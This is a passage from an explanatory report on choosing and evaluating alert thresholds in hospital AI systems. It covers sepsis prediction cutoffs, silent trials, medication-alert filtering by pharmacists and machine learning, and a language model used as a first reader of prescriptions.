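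- Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of non-cases that trigger no alert. The best cutoff is the one with the highest index.
- Euclidean distance treats each cutoff as a point on a graph of sensitivity against specificity. The best cutoff is the point closest to the corner where both are 100%.
- The F1 score is 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity). It is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two figures, and the best cutoff is the one with the highest score.
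- The alarm-based method starts from workload. Jang and colleagues looked for cutoffs that gave 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, a range taken from earlier studies, and then chose the one with the highest sensitivity among those with a specificity above 95%.

The results were far apart:

| Method | Cutoff | Sensitivity | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
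| Euclidean distance | 14 | 80% | 1.1% | 21.1 | 258 minutes |
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Alarm-based | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

In a hospital with 700 occupied beds, Youden's index would produce about 134 alarms a day, compared with 45 for the alarm-based cutoff and 5 for the F1 score. The alarm-based cutoff removes two thirds of the alarms that Youden's index would produce, but it lowers sensitivity by 20 points and shortens the warning by about half an hour.

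Youden's index produces so many alarms because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity. The Yongin analysis had about 7,400 positive scorings and 3.06 million negative ones, so one point of sensitivity is 74 more true positives, while one point of specificity is 30,600 fewer false positives. The index therefore allows up to 412 false positives for each additional true positive. That ratio follows entirely from how rare the event is, and no clinician chose it. In the Toronto table, where 22% of records were real cases, the index allows only 3.5 false alerts per catch, so the threshold it gave was much more reasonable.

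The F1 score has the opposite problem. When events are rare, PPV is very low at most cutoffs, which keeps the F1 score low. With a PPV of 2.9%, for example, the F1 score cannot exceed 6%, even if the model catches every case. Maximising the F1 score therefore leads to a very high cutoff, where PPV is better but the model misses most cases.

The alarm-based method is the most practical of the four, but the study does not prove that its cutoff is right. Jang and colleagues judged the other methods by the same range of 3 to 10 alarms that they used to choose their own cutoff, so the alarm-based method was bound to do well. Every cutoff from 23 to 39 falls within that range, while sensitivity drops from 67% to 44%, so clinicians still have to decide how many alarms they can handle and how much a missed case matters. Jang and colleagues also counted at most one alarm per patient per day, so staff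 could receive more than 6.4 alarms if the software repeats them.

Several of the study's authors work for AITRICS, which developed the model. This matters less for the comparison of cutoffs, which all use the same model, than for the finding that VC-MAES did better than older bedside scores.

Dutta and colleagues had the same problem with Youden's index in their silent test of Epic's sepsis model in Boston. The index gave a cutoff of 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases. But 21% of all hospital encounters reached that score, including many emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 encounters to find one case.

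### One sepsis model at four health systems

Even a carefully chosen cutoff may not suit another hospital. The largest comparison for version 2 of Epic's model comes from Wong and colleagues, who examined 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. At each one they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases, and then compared the other figures:

| Health system | Score giving 60% sensitivity | PPV | Specificity | Encounters with sepsis | Median warning time |
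|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 83% | 4.1% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 88% | 6.4% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 37 | 25% | 94% | 3.5% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 96% | 1.8% | 4.2 hours |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. One reason for the gap is that each site had tuned its copy of the model on its own past patients. The patients also differed. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before admission than the more complex sepsis that begins in hospital. The model separated cases from non-cases less well at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large referral hospitals with complicated patients.

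PPV also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital with a good model may therefore have a low PPV because few of its patients have sepsis.

The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they were included, Michigan's threshold would catch about 42% of its sepsis cases instead of 60%. Lowering the threshold cannot help these patients, because they have no reliable score before sepsis begins.

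Version 2 was still better than version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of only 7% to 14%. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because no site used an untuned copy. Tuttle and colleagues silently tested an untuned copy at three hospitals around Boston. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, it caught 62% of cases with a PPV of 14.5%, close to the result at Michigan.

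### Counting patients or counting predictions

Each hospital encounter is counted once in the four-system table, so each PPV is the chance that a patient who ever reaches the threshold will develop sepsis at some point during the stay. A nurse who has just received an alert may care more about the chance of sepsis in the next few hours, which is much lower.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission. By then the software has produced 240 scores, one every 15 minutes, and 12 were above the threshold, ten on the first evening and two in the last eight hours. Counting by patient gives one success, while counting by prediction, with sepsis in the next eight hours as the target, gives two correct predictions and ten false ones. A patient who never develops sepsis can add one false alert to the count by patient and dozens to the count by prediction.

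At the four health systems, staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 positive predictions for each one followed by sepsis at any time in the stay. The number rises to between 21 and 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and to between 24 and 69 for sepsis within 4 hours. Wong and colleagues consider the whole-stay figure useful for decisions such as putting a patient on a watchlist. The figures for the shorter periods are more relevant to an interruptive alert meant to prompt immediate action.

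Tuttle and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure for the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each correct one when they counted by patient, but an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each correct one when they counted by prediction. They argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is because the method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, and most of those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours), which left little time for a false alarm.

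Using one score per patient does not always make a model look better than using every score. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a model trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The AUC was about 0.67 whether they used each patient's highest score or every hourly score. Patients without sepsis had longer records, and a longer record tends to produce a higher maximum score by chance alone. When the researchers matched record lengths between the two groups, the AUC based on the highest score rose by 0.08. They recommend using every hourly score because it is closest to how the software works on a ward, whereas Tuttle and colleagues see drawbacks in both methods. Clinicians comparing two products should at least check that the vendors used the same method.

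### Silencing repeat alerts

A score can stay above the threshold for hours, so most hospitals would not want an alert for every high score. The software can be set to send no further alerts for a fixed period after each one. This greatly reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

In the Berlin data, with the threshold set for 80% sensitivity, the model would have sent 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. When Do and colleagues added a four-hour silent period, the rate fell to 0.14 an hour, or about 3 a day. But alarms for patients with sepsis fell by a similar proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silent period and also found far fewer alerts, but the PPV was still low.

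Silencing alerts can also hide one that staff need, as in the San Diego system when a nurse wrongly rules out infection. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed the alerts closer to onset. The fall may overstate the danger, because if a correct alert fires six hours before onset, an hourly count can treat the silence afterwards as repeated misses, although the alert has already warned staff. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting a sharp rise in the score end the silence, and could test this rule on the same records.

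The most useful test imitates the whole alert system, including the silence, and counts the alerts that staff would actually receive. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, did this for a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia with about 100 beds:

1. The model scored each child every hour for the whole stay.
2. A score above the threshold triggered an alert, followed by 12 hours of silence for that child.
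3. After a real emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation, the simulation ignored that child for 24 hours.
4. An emergency counted as caught if an alert had fired in the 24 hours before it.
5. The researchers repeated the simulation at different thresholds, and also tried scoring less often and silencing for 24 hours or not at all.

When set to catch 80% of emergencies, the model produced 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about 10 per 12-hour shift. Half of the alerts that preceded an emergency came at least 10 hours before it.

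The number needed to alert was 9.3 when counted by admission. But over the 60,251 patient-days in the test, the model would have sent about 12,000 alerts and caught roughly 400 emergencies, or about 30 alerts per emergency caught. The admission count is lower because it ignores repeat alerts for the same child. It also makes the difference between the model and the unit's existing rule-based tool look much smaller. When both caught 38% of emergencies, the older tool needed 1.6 times as many alerts per case as the model by the admission count, but it sent three times as many alerts per patient-day. A team that wants to know how busy its staff will be therefore needs the number of alerts per patient-day or per shift.

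### What a silent trial adds

A test on past records can give the model information that it would not have had at the time. A nurse may take a patient's blood pressure at 2:00 and enter it at 2:40, and the record keeps both times. If the test uses the earlier time, the model receives the reading 40 minutes sooner than it would on a ward. Yan and colleagues therefore use the time of entry. A silent trial checks for such errors directly, because the model runs on whatever data the live system contains at that moment.

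The length of the trial depends on how common the event is and how far ahead the model predicts. The invented hospital with 200 events a year has about 17 a month. If the true sensitivity is 60%, a one-month trial could easily give a result anywhere from 35% to 80%, while a full year would usually give one between 53% and 67%. If the model predicts death within six months, the team has to wait at least six months after the last prediction before counting the results.

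No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a statement about a review led by its researchers. That review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, screened 891 articles and included 75. Nearly all of the included studies reported technical measures such as AUC and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was really happening to the patient, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The studies also reported less about how people would use the tool. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidelines, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

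An automatic definition of a real case can be wrong, so it is important to check the output against the patient's real condition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. They counted 5,832 cases with the definition most common in research, 3,881 with the one for public health surveillance, and 2,366 with the one based on American quality reporting. With the first definition, the PPV at the cutoff from Youden's index was 11.4%. With the other two, it was 5.9% and 6.8%. A team could have clinicians review a sample of silent alerts and of patients without an alert, much as in an audit after launch.

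Once staff can see the alerts, the figures become harder to interpret. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the event, a correct alert will look false. With sepsis, a false alert can also look correct, because the usual definition requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may lead a doctor to order both for a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition. The four-system study has this weakness because version 2 was already sending alerts. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common than before the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred a silent test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

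Neither a silent trial nor a test on past records measures how staff respond to alerts. If a model catches 60% of cases and nurses act on half of those alerts, the alerts can affect the care of only 30% of cases, but either test would give only the 60%. Philadelphia's 10 alerts a shift may be manageable or too many, and the simulation can't show which.

Neither design shows whether patients benefit, because a correct alert is of little use if the team has already noticed the problem. To check for this, Dutta and colleagues left out scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics, which did not lower the AUC under the research definition. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from patients doctors were already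 worried about.

Other models' predictions can also reflect staff's concern about a patient. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, Boulanger (2026) tested a model for heart patients in intensive care and found an AUC of 0.816. A version using only 29 items about how staff had documented and managed the patient, with no physiological measurements, still had an AUC of 0.767. Removing those items from the full model lowered its AUC by only 0.007, so it performed almost as well without them. Still, a good AUC on old records is weak evidence that a model can detect a problem before staff do.

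*AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge these systems by patient outcomes, as they would a treatment. It suggests using silent trials to measure something closely related to the outcome before running a more expensive randomised trial. For an alert, one such measure is how often it would have fired before anyone began to investigate. That gives an upper limit on the number of patients it could help through earlier recognition.

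### Different thresholds for different patients

A single threshold can produce very different results in different groups. Tuttle and colleagues give figures by age for a threshold of 25:

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

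The model missed about two thirds of the cases in the youngest group and one third in the oldest. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of hospitalisations but about 60% of the false alerts. Lowering the threshold for young adults would catch more of their cases. It would also add false alerts, but that group had only about 60 in two and a half months. Raising it for older patients could remove hundreds of false alerts, but the model would also miss more cases in the group where sepsis is most common.

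Unequal sensitivity alone does not justify separate thresholds. Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so even a perfectly calibrated model would give high scores to a larger share of older patients. If a score of 25 meant the same risk at every age, and the benefit and harm of an alert were also the same, the threshold formula would give every age group the same threshold. Lowering it for younger patients would then trigger alerts for some of them while older patients at higher risk got none.

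The case for separate thresholds is stronger if the same score means a different risk in each group. The higher PPV among young patients is some evidence of this, but PPV averages over everyone above the threshold of 25, and in the youngest group it is based on only about 80 alerts. A better check is to compare the proportion of patients with scores close to 25 who developed sepsis in each age group. Separate thresholds can also make sense if the alert is more useful in one group, for example because doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in young adults.

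Estimates from small groups are uncertain. The model caught 19 of 54 patients, a sensitivity of 35%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. A hospital that sets a separate threshold for every small group will fit some of those thresholds to chance variation.

The software must also be able to identify a patient's group when it sends the alert. Dutta and colleagues found that Youden's index gave a cutoff of 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department, twice the cutoff for all encounters. But the hospital could apply this threshold only after the decision to admit, and even then it would flag 36% of these patients. The patient's current location is easier to use, and the model's AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours varied with it, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

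The Toronto hospital checks its models by sex, age, language, neighbourhood income and deprivation, but not by race or ethnicity, which its records do not contain. When a model performs unevenly, Yan and colleagues consider separate thresholds or separate models, and involve the project's clinical champion in deciding what would be fair. They note that a model often cannot meet every standard of fairness at once. In the Tufts figures, for instance, lowering the threshold for young adults would bring their sensitivity closer to that of older patients. It would probably also lower their PPV, so more of the young patients flagged would be tested for sepsis they do not have.

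## Pharmacists' review of medication alerts: which to keep, filter or redirect

In many hospitals, a pharmacist checks each medication order after the doctor enters it, so the hospital can do more than adjust alert thresholds. It can send the alerts to the pharmacist instead of the doctor, and the pharmacist can discard the useless ones and contact the doctor about the rest. Pharmacists also notice which alerts are repeatedly wrong, so they are well placed to help rewrite them.

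Pharmacists' recorded interventions can also serve as labels, the correct answers a model learns from, as in the anticoagulant system that Jeong and colleagues built. These labels are plentiful but incomplete. Pharmacists intervened on 1.1% of anticoagulant orders in the 2020 training data. When at least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant order from two days in 2024, they found errors in 12 of 466 orders, or 2.6%. The comparison is rough because it rests on only 12 errors and prescribing may have changed since 2020, but the gap is consistent with busy pharmacists missing some errors or not recording them.

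### What a hospital can do with an alert

Much of the evidence on changing medication alerts appears in Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*. The main options are:

- **Switch it off or change its severity grade.** In a randomised trial in intensive care, Bakker and colleagues turned on only the drug interaction alerts that they had judged relevant to that setting. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%.
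- **Add patient context.** A rule can hold back an interaction alert when the patient's data show that it does not apply. One set of such rules led to fewer alerts and a higher PPV.
- **Change the threshold.** Kawazoe and colleagues used machine learning to estimate new dose limits for the eight drugs that caused the most alerts at a Japanese hospital. The new limits would increase alerts for four of the drugs and reduce them for the other four, halving the total.
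- **Send it to a pharmacist.** Jeong and colleagues cite a study of PharmaCheck, a screening tool for adverse drug events, in which pharmacists' filtering raised the PPV from 20.1% to 71%. Prescribers then received far fewer false alerts, but pharmacists had to read all of them.

The intensive care trial is the strongest of these studies, and its result suggests that removing alerts can make prescribing safer. The evidence for other remedies is weaker. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), single-site studies have shown that severity tiers, required reasons for overriding severe alerts, and machine-learning filters are each feasible.

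### Erlangen: judging the alerts that remain

Erlangen University Hospital in Germany configured its alerts before staff saw them. Its medication software, Meona, is rule-based and had no risk score to set a threshold on, so a team that included pharmacists and doctors chose a setting for each of the software's 19 types of check. They kept 4 as pop-ups during prescribing, made 3 available only when a user clicks a check button, and switched off the other 12.

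Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, then examined the remaining alerts. They recorded every alert behind the check button at one moment for each of 160 patients in four departments, one to three days after admission. Two pharmacists independently judged all severe alerts and duplicate-prescription warnings, first for whether the content was correct and then for whether it mattered for that patient.

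| | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Displayed for the 160 patients | 1,799 |
| Judged by pharmacists | 647 |
| Correct in content | 535 |
| Correct and relevant to the patient | 105 |

Of the alerts the pharmacists judged, 16% were worth raising with a doctor. The share of correct alerts that were relevant ranged from 9% to 41% across departments, so a configuration that suits one department may not suit another. The pharmacists did not judge the 1,152 less severe alerts, some of which may also have mattered.

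At least 83 of the 112 incorrect alerts followed four patterns. In one, the software warned of excess potassium from products that contain very little of it, such as a common laxative. Correcting the rules behind these patterns would remove those alerts, but would raise the share of relevant alerts only from 16% to 19%.

The larger problem was the 430 alerts that were correct but irrelevant. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can both raise potassium, but the pharmacists considered a warning about the pair irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Another alert fires for the diabetes drug sitagliptin whenever kidney function is low, even if the doctor has already reduced the dose. Software that checked the dose could safely drop this alert. The potassium alert is harder to filter because a patient with a normal result today may have a high one next week, and the pharmacists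 looked only once.

On their weekly rounds, the pharmacists made 244 interventions for 150 patients. Alerts prompted 86 of these, and the pharmacists found the other 158 problems without the software's help. About half of the 158 concerned the choice of drug, including cases where a patient clearly needed a drug that nobody had prescribed. Doctors accepted 92% of all the interventions. Bauer and colleagues do not report how many of the 158 problems the 12 switched-off checks would have caught. A hospital would need that figure to know whether it had switched off too many checks.

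### Filters that hide alerts

A machine-learning filter works on top of an existing alert system. When an alert is about to fire, a model estimates the probability that the user will accept it, based on responses to millions of earlier alerts. The software hides the alert if the probability is below a cutoff.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) reports an early live test of a filter for shingles vaccine reminders. In a six-week pilot, the filter cut these reminders by 42.2%, with a small drop in vaccine orders. The risk of filtering out a reminder was low because a doctor can offer the vaccine at a later visit.

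Wrongly hiding a drug warning can do more harm than showing an unnecessary one. *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, a 2022 University of Utah study, set a limit on this error in advance. Doctors and pharmacists decided that the filter should hide fewer than 1% of the alerts that users would have accepted, and the researchers then found the cutoff that met this limit for each of five models. A better model could hide more alerts within the same limit. According to Graafsma and colleagues, the cutoffs ranged from a 1% to a 15% probability of acceptance, and the models hid between 14% and 54% of alerts.

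With a cutoff of 6%, the best model hid 294,871 alerts in the test data. Users had accepted 430 of these, or 0.9% of all accepted alerts. These figures imply that users had accepted about 9% of all the alerts and 19% of those the filter would still show. The test used past records, so it can't show whether users would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

Such a filter gives no reasons for hiding an alert, and it is hard to build into a rule-based system. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, therefore used machine learning to suggest changes to the rules themselves:

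1. They trained models on 2,991,823 alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which users had accepted 12.3%. These included reminders and workflow prompts as well as drug warnings.
2. Software turned the models' patterns into readable rules, such as "do not fire the warning about anti-inflammatory drugs in pregnancy on the postpartum ward".
3. Two experts on the team reviewed 1,000 random suggestions and set cutoffs for choosing among the rest. One cutoff required that users had failed to accept more than 98% of the alerts that the change would remove.
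4. The team compared the 1,727 suggestions that passed with changes the hospital had already made, and asked clinicians about the others.

They classed 96 suggestions as helpful. The hospital had already made 76 of these changes, at least in part, and clinicians endorsed the other 20. Together, the 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of all alerts. Two prompts accounted for 92% of that reduction, one about confirming that a patient is in bed and the other about unfinished medication lists at admission. The reduction in drug warnings would therefore have been small in absolute terms, although the pregnancy warning would have fired 21% less often.

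Vanderbilt's 9.3% is far below Utah's 54%, but the alerts were different, and a person had to approve each change at Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt had also spent six months of 2020 improving its alerts by hand, so a hospital that had done less might find more to remove.

### What has followed

In a follow-up at Vanderbilt, *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues used a large language model to summarise the comments users type when they dismiss an alert. A comment such as "already on half dose" would show what to change in the alert, which a count of dismissals cannot do. Language models can also suggest changes directly. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), experts rated ChatGPT's suggestions as relevant and easy to understand but accepted few of them.

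Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for improving hospital medication alerts. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and nobody had tested any of the ten at an outside hospital. One of the two, which covered selected drugs for child outpatients at a Korean university hospital, reduced alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. Its sensitivity was 81%, so it missed about one error in five.

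The other was MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that flags unusual prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that it produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system and over 8 times as many prescribing changes, but the second claim is true only per alert. Graafsma and colleagues reported that 43% of MedAware's alerts led to a change, compared with 5.3% of the older system's. But for every 1,000 prescriptions, the older system sent 371 alerts and MedAware sent 4, so the older system led to about 20 changes and MedAware to about 2. The older system also produced about 59 relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with 3 or 4 from MedAware. In that study MedAware ran alongside the old rules. A hospital that replaced its rules with such a system could lose most of its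 useful warnings.

MedGuard, the Taiwanese system that checks whether a diagnosis explains each drug, has also run in live clinics. Liu and colleagues report that it sent alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. Doctors could accept a recommendation by adding a missing diagnosis to the chart without changing the prescription, so the acceptance rate overstates how often they corrected dangerous prescriptions.

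### When users were wrong to dismiss the alert

A filter like the Utah one learns from users' past responses to alerts, which are sometimes wrong. If staff habitually ignore an important warning, the model assigns it a low probability of acceptance and the software hides it.

In the Vanderbilt project, software suggested hiding one alert from staff logged in to a behavioural health department because they rarely accepted it. The alert tells staff that a patient has screened positive for suicidal thoughts and needs an immediate safety assessment. The clinicians whom the team interviewed rejected the suggestion because the department a provider logs in from has no bearing on whether the patient is at risk. They recommended retraining the staff. Clinicians also rejected a suggestion to stop reminding nurses at one hospital to record children's weights, and again saw a need for staff education.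 In both cases a person read the suggestion before anything changed, whereas an automatic filter trained on the same data could have hidden the alerts without anyone noticing.

The error rate in the Utah study does not capture this problem, because it counts only hidden alerts that users had accepted. Users had dismissed the other 294,441 hidden alerts, and the calculation treats all of those dismissals as correct. If 1 in 100 of them was a mistake, the filter would hide about 2,900 warnings that mattered, nearly seven times the 430 counted as errors. The 1% limit is still useful, but it restricts only how often the filter disagrees with past users and does not limit harm to patients.

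Labels based on other routine records have similar faults. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes a trade-off between the quality and number of labels. One team trained a model to predict which orders doctors would cancel, although only about 70% of cancelled orders were true medication errors. Having experts judge each case gives better labels but takes so much time that the datasets are usually small.

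A hospital can combine the two by having pharmacists judge a sample of dismissed alerts before a filter learns from them. It can also exempt the most serious warnings from filtering. Alternatively, it can hide an alert only for a medical reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) proposes suppressing an allergy warning when the record shows that the patient has tolerated the drug, and cautions that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions.

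The problem can also grow after launch. Once the software hides an alert, nobody responds to it, so the next version of the model is trained without new evidence of whether that alert mattered. To collect that evidence, a hospital could still show a small random share of the alerts that the filter would hide.

### Models that choose which orders a pharmacist checks

A model can predict which orders need a pharmacist, instead of filtering existing alerts. *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, by Balestra, Chen and colleagues, describes one built at a New York hospital system with data from two weeks of July 2017. It uses the circumstances of the order, such as how many patients the doctor had dealt with in the past hour and how many drugs the doctor ordered at once, and no patient records.

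The team considered sending the model's warnings to doctors, who would soon stop trusting a system with many false alerts. They decided that the model suited pharmacists better. Pharmacists already check every order, so what matters is how many orders they can safely move down the queue. The researchers tested three cutoffs on 5,488 batches of orders:

| Cutoff | Batches flagged | Problems caught | Problems missed | Share of batches not flagged |
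|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 3,553 | 312 | 2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 848 | 242 | 72 | 85% |
| 0.83 | 250 | 130 | 184 | 95% |

They chose 0.076 using the F10 score, a variant of the F1 score that treats sensitivity as ten times as important as PPV. They had also set a limit of 5% on missed problems. The chosen cutoff missed only 0.6%, so a slightly higher one could have spared pharmacists more work and still met that limit. Moving from 0.076 to 0.5 would avoid about 38 false flags for each additional problem missed, which may be worthwhile for a prescriber's pop-up but is not for a pharmacist's queue. Some of the inputs were not routinely available in real time, so the hospital would have needed extra software to use the model.

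Jeong and colleagues' anticoagulant system is also designed to miss as few errors as possible. At the hospital that developed it, the system flagged 88 of 466 orders, including all 12 that needed an intervention. In later tests at two other hospitals, it flagged between 23% and 32% of orders and again missed none that needed an intervention. These are good results, but with 12 errors the true sensitivity could be as low as 74%. The main tests at the outside hospitals included 104 errors, which raises the lower limit to about 96%. Jeong and colleagues do not mention whether the reviewing pharmacists knew which orders the system had flagged. If the pharmacists knew, they may have checked the other orders less carefully.

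The paper also does not state the cutoff for the machine-learning part or who set it. The team tuned the model for accuracy, which is a weak measure here because only 1.1% of orders contain an error, so a model that flagged nothing would be 98.9% accurate. They did not adjust the cutoff for the outside hospitals. At one of them, the model contributed to 39% of the alerts, compared with 26% at the original hospital. The researchers think missing laboratory results were the likely cause.

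The PPV depends on the standard used to judge the alerts. Of the 88 alerts at the first hospital, pharmacists considered 78 clinically relevant (a PPV of 89%) and 76 useful, but only 12 led to an intervention (a PPV of 14%). The hospitals also applied the standards differently, despite joint training. At one outside hospital, pharmacists called only 26% of alerts useful, the same share that led to an intervention.

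### Choosing patients in Reims

Pharmacists can also use a model to decide which patients to see. When a patient is admitted, they compare the drugs the patient took at home with the hospital's prescription to find unintended differences. This takes about 50 minutes per patient, and pharmacists at the university hospital in Reims, France, did this for only 4.3% of admissions in 2022, choosing the patients at random. Abdo, Gallay and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk*, trained a model to rank patients by how likely they were to have such a difference.

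Abdo and colleagues tested the tool on 317 patients whom pharmacists had already checked. The tool had no score cutoff in this test. The team compared the 110 patients with the highest scores to 110 chosen at random, but they do not explain why they picked 110. Of the high-scoring patients, 45% had at least one discrepancy, compared with 21% of the random group. They describe this as a 113% improvement.

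However, the random group had unusually few patients with discrepancies. Of all 317 patients, 93 (29%) had one, so a random draw of 110 would typically include about 32 of them. This one included 23, which would happen by chance only about once in a hundred draws. Compared with the 29% rate, the improvement is about 53%. That is still useful, because finding the same 50 or so patients by random selection would take about 170 checks instead of 110, or some 50 extra hours of work. But the 110 checks would still miss more than 40 of the 93 patients.

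### A language model as first reader

Large language models can review a prescription without training on past interventions, which avoids the problem of faulty labels. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at a Chinese teaching hospital. The team ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on the hospital's own server so that patient data stayed in the hospital. For each drug, the software looked up the official package insert and added it to the prompt. The model then listed possible problems, with evidence, for a pharmacist to accept or dismiss.

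Two junior pharmacists, each with one or two years of experience, reviewed 213 past prescriptions. Each reviewed one half unaided and the other half with the model, two weeks apart. Pairing their results gave every prescription one unaided and one aided review by different pharmacists. Senior pharmacists who had not seen the results judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
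|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| False alarms among 151 appropriate ones | 9 | 15 | 5 |

The aided review's sensitivity came from the model, while the pharmacists removed false alarms. They dismissed 11 of the model's 77 flags. Ten of those dismissals were correct, and the other involved the only inappropriate prescription that the aided review missed. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 minutes, excluding the 15 to 30 seconds the model took beforehand to process each prescription.

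The researchers wrote a prompt specifying what the model should check, and the model either reported a problem or did not, with no numerical cutoff. This makes the balance between missed cases and false alerts harder to adjust, because a hospital would have to reword the prompt and test it again instead of changing a number.

The sample limits what the results can show about serious risks, because most of the errors were drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis, and none was a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The model may handle interactions poorly, since 8 of the 10 false statements the researchers found in its output concerned them. It also had no access to laboratory results or earlier prescriptions. More experienced pharmacists might benefit less from it, and a more capable model might do better.

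A larger share of alerts would be false where errors are rarer. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate and the model's PPV was about 80%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the PPV would fall to 53% if 10% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and to 35% if 5% were.

The model caught every inappropriate prescription, so the study could not test whether a pharmacist would notice an error the model missed. Pharmacists who work twice as fast may only glance at unflagged prescriptions. Liu and colleagues recommend that hospitals using such a system keep a full pharmacist review and regularly audit the prescriptions it does not flag.

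## Audits for missed serious risks

A missed case leaves no entry in the alert log, so auditors need other ways to find it. They can enter test orders with known errors, work back from patients who were harmed, review a sample of charts that had no alert, or search all the records by computer.

### Why a high NPV is weak evidence of safety

Ordinary allergy alerts cannot read an allergy that a doctor has typed into the notes as free text. Botero-Aguirre and García-Rivera (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification*, describe a language model that a Colombian hospital trained to find drug names and reactions in such notes. They ran it on 80,917 prescriptions from August and September 2024 and compared its output with a pharmacist's manual review:

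| | Model found a conflict | Model found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict with a recorded allergy | 78 | 25 | 103 |
| No conflict | 19 | 80,795 | 80,814 |

The model had an NPV of 99.97% but missed about a quarter of the conflicts (a sensitivity of 76%). Conflicts are so rare that even a system that never sent an alert would have an NPV of 99.87%. The rate of conflicts among unflagged prescriptions is more informative. About 1 in 3,200 of them still contained a conflict, compared with 1 in 790 of all prescriptions.

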